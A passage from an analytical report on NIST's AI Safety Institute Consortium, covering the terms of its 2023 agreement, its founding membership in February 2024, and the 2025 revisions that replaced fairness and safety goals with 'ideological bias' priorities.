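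The voluntary arrangement led to testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of government evaluations of the company's models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and other areas related to national security. By May 2026 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased, according to NIST's announcement of new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda.

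The government then pressed developers harder, again without using the consortium. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to 30 days before release. The order called participation voluntary, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI restricted a new model that month at the administration's request, and that Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with a government directive. In August the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing such models. It had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

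## The 2023 agreement: information, results, inventions and liability

Members could bring confidential data, software and ideas into the consortium, although developers that let the government test unreleased models did so under separate agreements. Articles 4, 5 and 7 of the 2023 agreement, along with article 3.4 on contractors, cover how this material is handled. NIST appears to have drawn these terms mainly from two older contracts. The rules on confidential information are close to those in NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), its template for research with a single partner. The rules on inventions resemble those in its cybersecurity centre's example agreement. Together, these terms suit a company that wants to share confidential information with NIST better than one that wants to patent what it discovers with NIST's help.

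### Keeping a member's secrets

The agreement protects "proprietary information", meaning confidential scientific, business or financial information that a member developed at private expense and marked as proprietary. If Birch, the imaginary university, wrote its test questions with a federal grant, they would not be proprietary even if Birch marked them, because it did not develop them at private expense. Universities and non-profits that depend on public grants therefore get less from this protection than companies do.

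Marking is easy to forget when people share information by talking. An engineer from Alder, the imaginary AI developer, might mention an unreleased model's failure on a certain test during a working-group call with rival companies and not mark the information as proprietary. Under the exceptions in NIST's templates, information also stops being proprietary once its owner tells a third party who has no duty to keep it confidential. A large company can train its staff to avoid this, but Cedar, the three-person non-profit, might learn the rule only after losing the protection.

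NIST must use its "best efforts" to keep the marked information it receives from members confidential. This sounds stricter than the "reasonable efforts" with which the parties carry out the research, but neither phrase guarantees a result, and American courts disagree about how much the two differ.

The main exception concerns the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. NIST may release a member's secrets if that act or another law requires it to. The 2018 template, whose wording is nearly identical, requires NIST to tell its partner promptly about any request for the partner's information and to consult it before releasing anything. But NIST decides what it can lawfully withhold, and it is not liable if it or a court concludes that the information must be released.

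The CRADA statute, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, narrows this exception in practice by barring NIST from disclosing a partner's trade secrets. NIST should therefore not normally release Alder's unpublished test scores in response to a request. But Alder and NIST might disagree about what is confidential. For example, if Alder considered even the name of a test it failed commercially sensitive and NIST disagreed, Alder would probably have to go to court to stop the release.

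NIST may not share a member's proprietary information, such as an unpublished red-teaming method, with non-federal members. This restriction does not cover federal agencies that belong to the consortium, so NIST could still share the information with them.

This protects Alder from its competitors but hinders joint research. If Alder wants Birch to try the method, the two need their own confidentiality agreement. Ten members that wanted to exchange secrets freely would need either one contract that all ten accepted or up to 45 contracts between pairs. Alder also needs a separate agreement before it shares secrets with the outside contractors that NIST pays to help with the research. Companies with legal departments sign such agreements routinely, but Cedar's legal bill for just one could exceed the annual membership fee.

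Under the agreement, sharing confidential information with NIST is fairly safe, but sharing it with anyone else takes a fair amount of work, so most members probably found it simplest not to bring any.

### Results before publication

The agreement treats research results differently from the information that members bring to the research. Each member exchanges its results with NIST, and these results stay within the consortium until NIST publishes the "collective results", meaning the results of all members. Members get 30 days to check the draft for proprietary information. After NIST publishes the collective results, each member may publish its own.

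Suppose Birch finishes an experiment in March. NIST circulates a draft of the collective results in September, members have until October to check it, and NIST publishes in November. Birch can then publish its own paper, eight months after finishing the work, but it would have to wait two years if NIST took that long.

The 30-day check does not let members veto findings they dislike. Under it, Alder could ask NIST to take out details of its unreleased model, but could not block a finding that models like its own are easy to trick.

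The wait is hardest on universities and research groups, whose staff need publications and whose doctoral students need to finish their theses. It is also worse in AI than in most fields, because a result about a particular model can be out of date within months. Under the 2018 template for single partners, by contrast, either side can publish once the other has had 30 days to review the text. The longer wait has a purpose in a large consortium: it stops a company from publicising the part of a joint study that makes its product look good before anyone can see the rest.

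In return, members see results before outsiders do, which is a particular problem for tests of AI. If Birch shares its questions with the consortium, Alder could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would then partly reflect memorization. If Birch published the questions, every developer could do the same. If Birch developed the questions with private money, it could instead give them only to NIST as proprietary information, but then other members could not check their quality.

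The agreement also gives a member little assurance about results that NIST produces itself. In *Flow Cytometry Quantitation Consortium* (2016), a notice about research on measuring microscopic particles, NIST promised to use its statutory power to withhold for up to five years any such data that identified a participant's particles. It made no such promise to members of the AI consortium. If NIST ran Alder's software and found a flaw, the finding would be NIST's own result and not a secret that Alder had supplied. The statute would still allow NIST to withhold the finding, but Alder would depend on NIST choosing to do so.

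### Was the work "open and transparent"?

On its FAQ page, NIST repeated the Federal Register notice's promise of "open and transparent" work and referred readers to the agreement for its intellectual property terms.

The agreement fits this promise if "open" describes the finished work. Anyone can read a guideline that NIST publishes, and the agreement puts the consortium's inventions in the public domain. But outsiders, including applicants still waiting to join, could not follow the research as it happened, because they could not see the consortium's results until NIST published them.

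More than two years later, outsiders still knew little about what the members had been doing. The 2023 notice set out the consortium's tasks, and NIST published an account of the members' December 2024 meeting, although a short account by the organiser is a poor substitute for minutes. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, from May 2026, therefore went slightly too far in reporting that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

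Journalist Todd Feathers filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, asking NIST for the agendas and minutes of every consortium meeting, including those of its steering committee and working groups. MuckRock, a site through which people file such requests, lists it as completed. Even if NIST released everything, requiring readers to file a formal request for an agenda falls short of the openness that the notice promised.

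The agreement's rule on results mainly restrains members, while NIST decides when to publish, so the agreement does not explain why NIST published so little. NIST could have posted minutes with members' secrets removed.

There is a reasonable case for closed discussions, because engineers from competing companies will speak more freely without an audience, and a half-finished benchmark can mislead people who take its scores seriously. These reasons apply much less to basic facts, such as which groups had met and what they had discussed. NIST could have published those facts with little harm to anyone.

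### Who owns an invention

Articles 5.1 to 5.3 of the agreement, on inventions, separate what a member already owned from what it creates in the consortium's research. For example, a member called Alder might lend the consortium a program it owns, which sends thousands of harmful requests to a chatbot and counts how many the chatbot answers. While using the program, an Alder engineer and a NIST scientist might devise a new way of choosing requests that finds the same weaknesses with a tenth of the attempts.

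- The program is a "member contribution", the agreement's category for material and equipment that a member lends to the work. Alder still owns it, and NIST may use it for the consortium's research.
- The new method goes into the public domain. Neither Alder nor NIST may patent it, and anyone may use it for free, including Alder's competitors.

Alder can build the method into its program and sell the improved version, but it cannot stop a competitor from doing the same.

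Alder gave up the option of an exclusive licence, which it would have had under the CRADA statute's default rules. Under the 2018 template, which keeps that option, Alder and NIST would have owned the method jointly, and Alder would have been responsible for filing a US patent application. Once either side gave notice of a planned application, Alder would have had three months to ask for a licence to NIST's share. Negotiations could then have lasted six months, or nine if both sides agreed. If the negotiations succeeded, Alder could have been the only company selling software that used the method.

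NIST could not omit this required option, so members decline it by signing the agreement. NIST explained the reasoning more fully in its 2026 agreement for the food-testing consortium, in which the member acknowledges NIST's offer of the option and declines it. The offer is rather theoretical, since a member cannot accept it and still sign the standard terms.

The cybersecurity agreement has the same public-domain rule. In that agreement, NIST applies the rule even to inventions that a member's staff make alone, and forbids copyright claims on anything the parties write for the project. This is a large concession for a software company, because much of what its staff produce is code.

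The rule makes sense for a body that writes tests, because a benchmark is most useful when everyone uses it, and a developer that held the patent could charge its rivals to use it. But the rule also gives companies a reason to keep their most inventive people away from the consortium, or to have them work on promising ideas elsewhere. It could also cause disputes about where an idea came from. If Alder's engineer thought of the method while working on one of Alder's own products, Alder would want records to prove it.

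Large AI developers probably lost little under the rule, because they make their money from models. Organisations whose main work is testing lost more. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, were both on the first member list that NIST published. A new testing method is more central to their work than to that of Apple, which was also on the list.

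An exception lets NIST's contractors keep their inventions. It comes from a separate law on federally funded research, the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, which lets non-profits and small businesses keep title to what they invent with government money. The contractor must tell the agency about the invention, normally decide within two years whether to keep it, and apply for a patent if it does. The government gets a free licence. If a university researcher working for NIST under contract had invented the new method alone, the university could have patented it and charged Alder to use it. Alder would have had no such right over a method that its own engineer devised for the consortium.

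### Licences, losses and exports

Under article 7.1, the agreement overrides any click-to-accept licence on software that a member lends. Otherwise, a NIST scientist who clicked "accept" to run Alder's program might have agreed, on the government's behalf, not to publish any test of it. The clause mainly inconveniences software companies, which have to give up their standard terms and rely on the agreement.

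Neither NIST nor a member can claim lost profits or indirect losses from the other, which makes the promise to protect secrets less valuable. If NIST carelessly sent Alder's unpublished method to a competitor, most of the damage would be Alder's lost sales, and Alder could not recover those under the agreement.

Members also indemnify the US government, meaning they promise to cover certain of its losses. The wording is close to the 2018 template's. Under the template, NIST's partner covers claims over harm to the partner's own staff during the work, unless NIST's gross negligence or wrongful acts caused the harm. The partner also covers claims arising from its use of NIST's research. NIST makes no matching promise to the partner.

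For example, Cedar might use a method from the consortium to audit a hospital's diagnostic software and report that the software is safe. If a patient is then harmed and sues both Cedar and the government, the claim against the government might well fail, but Cedar could still have to pay for the government's losses. Alder could afford this, but Cedar might have to close. Under Appendix B, federal agencies do not bear this risk.

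Indemnity is also a familiar problem for universities. *Contract Accord 2* (2020), guidance from UIDP, a partnership of universities and companies, calls the general question of who pays when research goes wrong "tricky". Carnegie Mellon University's *Indemnification* explains that the university cannot offer companies mutual indemnity, because a lawsuit over a company's commercial use of research could put its endowment at risk. Carnegie Mellon was still on the consortium's first member list. This is compatible with its policy, because the consortium's indemnity protects the government and concerns the university's own use of the results. Indemnity can be harder for public universities and state agencies, because many states restrict their power to promise to cover someone else's losses.

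No university, state body or company appears to have objected publicly to the consortium's terms, but this is weak evidence that everyone found them acceptable. An organisation whose lawyers rejected the indemnity would have had little reason to announce it, and would just be missing from the member list.

Members must also obey US export-control law. Under NIST's cybersecurity agreement, a member must get any licence the law requires before giving controlled technical data to foreign nationals, including those it employs. A similar duty would matter little to a bank that contributes advice on risk management, but a chip maker such as AMD, or a university laboratory with many international students, would have to check who could see controlled data.

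### Using NIST's name

Under Articles 7.4 and 7.5, members need NIST's approval to use its name in advertising, but they may use one approved statement without asking. In the cybersecurity agreement's version of this statement, the member says that it is collaborating with NIST in the consortium and gives the consortium's purpose. The member also says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used in it.

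Alder could therefore put the approved statement on its website but could not advertise its chatbot as "tested with NIST". The restriction probably hurts small consultancies and auditors the most, because a connection with NIST would help them win clients, whereas a famous developer hardly needs one. NIST tightened the rules on public statements in 2026.

### Comparison with the food-testing agreement

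NIST's 2026 agreement for its food-testing consortium helps show which of these terms relate to AI. Members of that consortium measure nutrients and contaminants in food and compare their methods.

| Subject | AI consortium, 2023 | Food-testing consortium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' secrets | Members may give NIST marked secrets | The parties exchange no secrets |
| NIST's contractors | Members need separate agreements to share secrets with them | NIST may share members' material and information with them |
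| Unpublished results | Stay within the consortium | Stay within the consortium |
| Check before publication | 30 days | At least 30 days |
| Members' names in results | No system of codes | NIST replaces each name with a code |
| Confidential data that NIST produces from a member's contribution | No promise of five-year protection | NIST withholds it for five years |
| Property that members contribute | Members keep ownership | Members keep equipment, but normally do not get material back |
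| New inventions | Public domain, except for contractors' rights | Public domain, except for contractors' rights |
| Click-through licences | The agreement overrides them | No specific clause |
| Indemnity and lost profits | Members indemnify the government, and neither side can claim lost profits | The same |

The rules on inventions, joint publication and liability mostly use NIST's standard wording for consortia. A company that disliked giving up its patents would have faced the same rule in a NIST consortium on food testing.

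The permission to share proprietary information is the clearest departure. In the Federal Register notice for the food-testing consortium, NIST told applicants that it would neither share nor accept such information. NIST's agreement for laboratories testing dietary supplements and the cybersecurity example have the same ban. NIST presumably made an exception for AI because companies held much of what it needed to know about the most capable models. It reused wording it had written for single partners, which may be why sharing proprietary information among many members is so cumbersome.

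The override of click-through licences has more to do with software than with AI. NIST had already used it in cybersecurity, but it would not be needed for food samples, which don't come with such licences.

The codes let a food laboratory that measures badly take part without competitors learning its name. AI companies might have welcomed the same anonymity, but it would have been harder to provide because only a few companies build the largest models, and a model's style of answering can reveal which one it is.

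NIST's food-testing agreement gives five years' protection to confidential data that NIST produces from members' contributions. The AI agreement does not, which is odd because AI companies may bring secrets and food laboratories bring none. NIST wrote the food-testing agreement more than two years after the AI agreement, so it may have improved its standard terms in the meantime. But it had promised similar protection to the flow-cytometry consortium in 2016, so it knew about the option when it wrote the AI agreement. It may have wanted to keep more freedom to publish what it learned about AI systems.

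## The launch in February 2024: who joined and who was absent

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's first members on 8 February 2024, about three months after NIST opened the call and less than eight weeks after the date on the agreement they had to sign. The day before, she had named the leaders of the AI Safety Institute, which would house the consortium. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser on economic policy, became director, and Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

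### What officials said the consortium was for

Raimondo told reporters that the consortium would connect the institute's research and testing with everyone else working on AI. FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders* quotes her as saying that the institute could not do this work "in a bubble" separate from industry.

NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, gave a more practical reason in remarks published as *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*. She argued that working with many kinds of organisation improves NIST's guidance and increases "buy-in", so that more people use it. A bank that has spent a year debating a guide to AI risk is probably more likely to adopt it than one that first sees it after publication.

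Locascio also had foreign governments and companies in mind. The day before the launch, she said at an event hosted by the Information Technology Industry Council that voluntary standards adopted by industry can grow into international ones, according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium*. The council was on the member list the next day.

Tabassi told reporters that officials were looking to the consortium and the institute for a "long-lasting approach" to the tasks in President Biden's executive order, FedScoop reported. Most of those tasks were due within nine months, so officials already expected the consortium to continue after the deadlines.

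The U.S. Department of Commerce made a bolder claim in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, calling the consortium the largest collection of "test and evaluation teams" so far. The member list does not show whether this was true, because it names organisations rather than teams. Many members, such as the Free Software Foundation and the National Retail Federation, were not known for testing AI. The list better fits Raimondo's description at the press conference, which included AI users and "interested groups" as well as developers and researchers.

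After the launch, Raimondo moderated a discussion with some members. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable* lists nine attendees: Accenture, Amazon, EqualAI, IBM, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman, Pfizer, SAS Institute and the University of Maryland. Seven of these are companies, as expected for a meeting of "developers and deployers". The participants discussed prioritizing evaluations of AI models, teaching good safety practice, and making national approaches compatible.

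Officials said less about funding. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led AI ethics work at Accenture and Twitter, told VentureBeat that the institute was an "unfunded mandate" because the president had created work by executive order without money from Congress. Humane Intelligence, the non-profit Chowdhury ran, still joined the consortium.

### Counting the members

The first member list, which NIST published as its "inaugural cohort", has 225 lines. Humane Intelligence appears twice, under B and under H, which leaves 224 distinct names. TechRadar's *Top tech firms sign up for new White House AI safety consortium* gave the total as 228. The difference could come from an earlier version of the list or a counting error.

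The 224 entries do not correspond exactly to 224 organisations. The University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each have two entries, for different research centres, while Stanford has one entry that covers three. GitHub has its own entry although Microsoft owns it. Some participants have no entry. OpenSSF (2024), a project on the security of open-source software, announced that it was taking part along with other Linux Foundation projects, but the only Linux Foundation entry is for the foundation's AI and data arm.

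The table sorts the 224 names by each organisation's main activity in early 2024 and counts each name once.

| Kind of member | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other technology companies | 47 | 21% | Cisco, Intel, Scale AI, Credo AI |
| Universities and colleges | 38 | 17% | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Scripps College |
| Civil-society groups, labour, think tanks and other non-profits | 33 | 15% | Center for Democracy and Technology, UnidosUS, RAND |
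| Consultancies, auditors and law firms | 22 | 10% | Deloitte, DLA Piper, BABL AI |
| Trade, professional and standards bodies | 21 | 9% | Bank Policy Institute, IEEE, Frontier Model Forum |
| AI developers | 19 | 8% | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Defence and government contractors | 13 | 6% | Northrop Grumman, Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir |
| Banks and other financial companies | 10 | 4% | JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Visa |
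| AI safety research groups | 8 | 4% | METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research |
| Health providers and companies | 6 | 3% | Cleveland Clinic, Pfizer, Boston Scientific |
| Companies in other industries | 4 | 2% | BP, Deere & Company |
| Public bodies | 3 | 1% | California Department of Technology |

"AI developers" means organisations that had trained their own large language or image models. Adobe and Salesforce count as developers, as do two non-profits, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and EleutherAI. Scale AI does not, because its main business was supplying training data to developers. "AI safety research groups" means organisations that mainly study severe risks from advanced AI. University research centres count as universities, even those that work much like think tanks, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

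Someone else could reasonably put 20 or 30 of these members in different categories. Palantir sells software to companies as well as to armies, BABL AI could be a technology company, and some of the smallest consultancies are hard to place. The counts of universities and public bodies are much more certain, as is the count of banks, which is seven, excluding Visa, Mastercard and the investment company Vanguard.

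### What kind of group it was

Businesses made up roughly half of the membership. Trade bodies also joined, so some companies were represented more than once. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each joined, as did the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body those four companies had founded in 2023. The big banks joined in their own names, alongside the Bank Policy Institute, the Institute of International Finance and two groups that work on cybersecurity in finance.

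NIST's Consortium Manager made the final decisions, so ten financial companies could not outvote eight safety research groups, although the companies could send more people to the calls.

The 19 AI developers were a small share of the members but included almost every American company then building the most capable models. NIST had no power to inspect these companies, so their presence was probably the most useful result of the call. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the most obvious American absentee. The list also includes developers based abroad, such as Cohere in Canada and Stability AI in Britain, but none based in China.

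The eight safety research groups were Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, Gladstone AI, METR, Redwood Research and SaferAI. Several were tiny compared with a company like Google. But METR and Apollo Research specialised in testing whether models have dangerous abilities, the subject of one of the consortium's five working groups. A few of their researchers could have contributed more to that group than a large delegation from a company that mainly buys AI.

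Ten health organisations joined: six providers and companies, two industry coalitions on health AI, Baylor College of Medicine, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public health-insurance programmes. Hospitals and insurers mostly use AI built by others, so they could tell NIST how a system behaves after it leaves the developer.

At least eight members sold audits of AI systems or tools for checking and securing them. They included Credo AI, Trustible, Lumenova AI, Citadel AI, Robust Intelligence, Cranium AI, BABL AI and ORCAA, the auditing company founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. These companies knew a lot about how testing works in practice. They also stood to gain customers if NIST advised organisations to test more, even though its guidance would be voluntary.

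The 33 non-profits include large research organisations, such as RAND and SRI International, that do a lot of work for the government. Others speak for people whom AI systems might harm. The National Fair Housing Alliance works against housing discrimination, UnidosUS is a Latino civil-rights organisation, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center campaigns on surveillance and data. NIST had good reason to want these groups, because a red-teamer at a model developer may never think to check whether a tenant-screening tool treats applicants fairly.

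Labour had one representative, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the largest federation of American unions. NIST marked it as provisional. FedScoop included "unions" in its description of the membership, which overstated labour's presence. Employers were far better represented, through the large companies on the list.

The public sector was also less represented than officials suggested. The member list has two state technology agencies, from California and Kansas, and no city or county, although the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the consortium included "state and local governments". The department also said in the announcement that the consortium would work with organisations from "like-minded nations". The founding members included several foreign companies and research groups but no foreign government.

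### The five provisional members

NIST put the words "Provisional Member" after five names:

- the AFL-CIO Technology Institute;
- the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together hospitals and technology companies;
- Lucid Privacy Group, a privacy consultancy;
- Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion;
- Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information.

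NIST did not define the term on the list. It most likely means that NIST had accepted these organisations but they had not finished signing the agreement.

The best evidence comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which is not on the list. In mid-May 2024 a research group at the university announced that it had joined the consortium. The announcement, carried by Newswise and the university's Coordinated Science Laboratory, dates the university's provisional membership to 8 February, the day of the launch. So Illinois had some kind of standing with NIST for about three months before it publicised its membership. The university did not give a reason for the delay, but one would expect a delay of that length if a public university's lawyers were reviewing a contract with an indemnity clause.

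NIST's procedure fits this reading too. NIST wrote on its FAQ page that applicants would be "selected or declined", and it required those it selected to sign a CRADA. A provisional member was probably an organisation that had been selected but had not yet signed, and some were probably still in that position at the launch.

"Provisional" probably did not mark members that were joining under a different kind of contract. NIST reserved such contracts for bodies that the law bars from signing a CRADA, and the law generally does not bar companies such as Thomson Reuters and Stability AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services did not have the label, even though, as a federal agency, it could not be the outside partner in a CRADA.

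NIST might also have given these five a trial period because it was unsure what they could contribute. It is hard to see why NIST would have doubted Stability AI, a well-known developer, while accepting one-person consultancies without reservation. But only a statement from NIST could rule out this explanation.

CHAI and Thomson Reuters appear without the label on the member page that NIST updated in October 2026, so they presumably completed their paperwork. The other three are not on the page. They may never have signed, or they may have signed and left.

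If "provisional" meant "not yet signed", the other 219 listed members had completed some kind of agreement by the launch. That would be fast for a contract with rules on patents, export controls and liability. It would also explain why the first list included so many small firms, which can often sign as soon as the owner has read the contract.

Until they signed the agreement, provisional members would not have had its protection for confidential information and would not have promised to keep other members' unpublished results within the consortium. NIST therefore had good reason to keep them away from confidential work, although it did not publish what they could attend.

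Stability AI announced that it was "joining" the consortium but did not mention that its status was provisional. Anyone who relied on members' own announcements would have counted it as a full member.

### Why members said they joined

Many members issued statements, and many of these used the same words. In *GRAIL joins new Department of Commerce consortium dedicated to AI safety*, Purdue University described its AI governance laboratory as joining more than 200 of the nation's leading AI organisations in a Department of Commerce initiative. The trade association SIIA used almost the same sentence, as did Illinois in May and UNC Charlotte (2024) in October, eight months after the launch. The members were very probably working from a model press release.

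Scale AI and the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Joins the NIST Artificial Intelligence Safety Consortium* had another sentence in common, about working with NIST on "science-based and empirically backed guidelines". NIST's cybersecurity agreement gives members a statement they may publish without asking permission. The shared sentence may well be the AI consortium's version of that statement, since both name the collaboration and then give its purpose.

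The shared sentences contain very little about why anyone joined. The executives' own quotations are more useful, though a press office probably approved each one.

Large technology companies mostly talked about standards. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called cooperation between industry, government and civil society essential for "common standards", as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. Cisco's Nicole Isaac wanted a "holistic, simplified approach", according to Crouse. A company that sells the same product to thousands of customers saves money if they all ask the same safety questions, and saves more if it helped write those questions. No company gave this as a reason, but at least one had probably thought of it.

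Others appealed to national interest. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the institute would help ensure the responsible use of AI "made in the United States". John Brennan of Scale AI said in a statement carried by Insurance Journal that the work would strengthen the country's position as the global leader in AI. In remarks quoted by FedScoop, he also praised the administration for recognising testing and red-teaming as the best ways to make AI safe. Scale AI sold such testing, so his praise also served the company's commercial interests.

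For smaller companies, the consortium's subject was often their whole business. Shea Brown, the chief executive of BABL AI, said in a press release quoted by BigDATAwire (2024) that a measurement science for AI fitted the company's mission, and described the company's work auditing algorithms for bias and safety. Gaurav Pal, who ran the government contractor stackArmor, spoke of offering "proven solutions to the federal government", according to MeriTalk. The consortium could not buy anything from stackArmor, because NIST cannot pay a partner under a CRADA, but membership could still introduce the company to officials who might buy from it outside the consortium.

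Non-profits emphasised public trust and the chance to influence the work. In *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), Dan Correa, chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists, argued that rigorous analysis of AI's effects was essential to public trust. The federation offered its knowledge of science policy. The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum was more candid about what it would gain, writing in *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* that it hoped to "learn from and engage leaders across the space".

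Universities combined public service with publicity for their own research. ARLIS, the University of Maryland's applied research laboratory for defence and intelligence agencies, wanted to help coordinate policy and methods for AI assurance across the federal government. Lav Varshney, who led the Illinois group, hoped to contribute to public policy and to socially responsible AI. *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (Nolan, 2024) reported that the University at Albany had been "selected". The Future of Privacy Forum said it was "honored" to be on the list.

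These last two phrases suggest that prestige was part of the appeal. For $1,000 a year, a small organisation could appear on a public list with OpenAI, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. Admission itself was little distinction, because NIST's published rule was to take complete letters in the order they arrived.

Stability AI gave one of the fuller explanations for joining. It argued that better ways to evaluate and reduce risk would require joint effort, and presented membership as a continuation of earlier steps, such as signing the White House's voluntary AI commitments and letting the public test its models at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. Because it released many of its models openly, it had a particular interest in whether NIST's guidance would treat open models as a danger. Its announcement praised openness but did not mention that concern.

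### Who was absent

Several well-known organisations were missing from the first list. Besides xAI, they included Mistral, a French developer of language models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Two critics of the technology industry were also absent: the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online.

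An organisation could be absent because it never applied, because NIST did not choose it, or because NIST chose it but it could not or would not sign the agreement. Some of the absent organisations joined later, but that alone does not show why they were missing at first.

NIST received more than 600 letters for this first list of 224 names, so hundreds of applicants must have been in one of the last two positions at the launch. NIST did not publish their names, so only an organisation's own statement or its correspondence with NIST could show what happened. The documents support the following conclusions.

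| Organisation | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois | Described itself as a provisional member from 8 February 2024 | NIST had accepted it by the launch, and it announced its membership later |
| Clifford Chance, a law firm | Announced its participation in May 2024 | It joined after the first list, and had probably applied by January |
| UNC Charlotte | Announced its participation in October 2024 | It joined after the first list, and had probably applied by January |
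| xAI, Future of Life Institute, Oracle | On NIST's member page in October 2026 | They joined later, but whether they applied in the first round is unknown |
| Mistral, AI Now Institute, EFF, MIRI | Not on NIST's member list in February 2024 or October 2026 | Nothing about whether they applied |

NIST stopped taking letters on 15 January 2024, so unless it made an exception, Clifford Chance (2024) and UNC Charlotte had both applied before the launch. At that point they could still have been waiting for NIST to choose them or for their own lawyers to approve the agreement. The Federal Register (2023) notice mentioned a possible "continuing opportunity" for organisations that NIST did not select at first, so an applicant that NIST passed over in February had not necessarily been rejected.

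Illinois comes closest to a documented case of an organisation that NIST had selected but that had not yet signed the agreement, though the missing signature is inferred. No organisation is known to have refused to sign after NIST selected it. No documents show NIST rejecting an applicant either, although its FAQ page shows that it was prepared to.

For the five prominent absentees, it is tempting to work out the answer from what each one believes. AI Now might have distrusted a project with so many companies in it, MIRI might have thought that better measurement would not make advanced AI safe, and Mistral might have seen little point in helping an American agency. All of these are plausible guesses, but organisations with similar views or circumstances joined:

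- The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Free Software Foundation were members, so campaigning against powerful technology companies did not keep an organisation out.
- Data & Society, a research institute that often criticises the industry's products, was also a member.
- The Center for AI Safety joined, although it had organised a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.
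- Cohere and Stability AI joined from abroad, so a foreign headquarters was no bar to Mistral.

The reason for xAI's absence is also uncertain. The company was less than a year old and had a small staff, which might explain why it did not apply, but many younger and smaller companies did. It later joined, which shows that it eventually found the terms acceptable, but by then both the company and the consortium had changed a great deal. The Future of Life Institute, whose absence Crouse had called "interesting" in 2024, also joined later.

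Absence was a limited disadvantage for these organisations, because they could still comment on NIST's public drafts, as anyone could, and members had not promised to follow the finished guidance. But they missed early access to members' results and the chance to argue in the working groups before a draft existed. xAI therefore had less influence over tests that customers might later ask it to run. Objections from the EFF or AI Now would reach NIST only after the members had settled much of the text, when it is harder to change.

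## How the agreement was rewritten in 2025 and 2026

Organisations that joined the consortium in 2024 agreed to a research plan that NIST could later change by offering every member the same amendment. NIST has since sent members new terms twice. It sent the first set in early March 2025 and the second in mid-2026, after renaming the consortium.

### The March 2025 version

The magazine Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST, in its first rewrite of the agreement, had deleted AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of members. The Federal Register notice that founded the consortium had included all three among its 17 areas of expertise. According to Wired, NIST had also deleted a passage encouraging members to find and fix discriminatory behaviour by AI models, such as behaviour linked to race, gender, age or wealth. It had removed references to authenticating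 digital content, tracing its origin and labelling AI-generated material, although authentication was one of the consortium's nine original tasks.

In their place, NIST asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. It also asked one working group to develop testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

Fairness and ideological bias require different tests. To test a lending model for fairness, a researcher might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race and compare the decisions. To test a chatbot for ideological bias, the researcher might ask it to write speeches for politicians of both parties and check whether it refuses one side more often. A laboratory could easily do both. NIST did not forbid fairness research, but the new list of skills gave members no basis for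 pursuing it inside the consortium, and NIST's Consortium Manager had the final say over what the groups did.

Wired quoted two researchers who asked not to be named. One, whose organisation worked with the AI Safety Institute, feared reprisals and predicted that ordinary people would face AI that was unfair, discriminatory and unsafe. The other, who had worked with the institute, asked what it even meant for humans to flourish. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit AI developer and founding member of the consortium, thought the changes came mostly from the White House and was not surprised that the plan had to change for the work to survive.

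These reactions are compatible, because the first researcher was predicting the rewrite's effects and Biderman was explaining its cause. The prediction probably overstates the agreement's influence. Members had never promised to follow the consortium's guidance, so deleting "fairness" did not release any company from a duty. A slower harm is more likely. If NIST stops developing tests for discrimination, a hospital or bank that wants to check a product will have fewer good tests to choose from.

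### The administration's reasons

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, supports Biderman's explanation. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2025, and the Federal Register (2025) published it eight days later. According to the order, America leads in AI because of its free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurs, and keeping this lead requires AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order makes it national policy to strengthen American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". NIST's additions in March repeat much of this wording.

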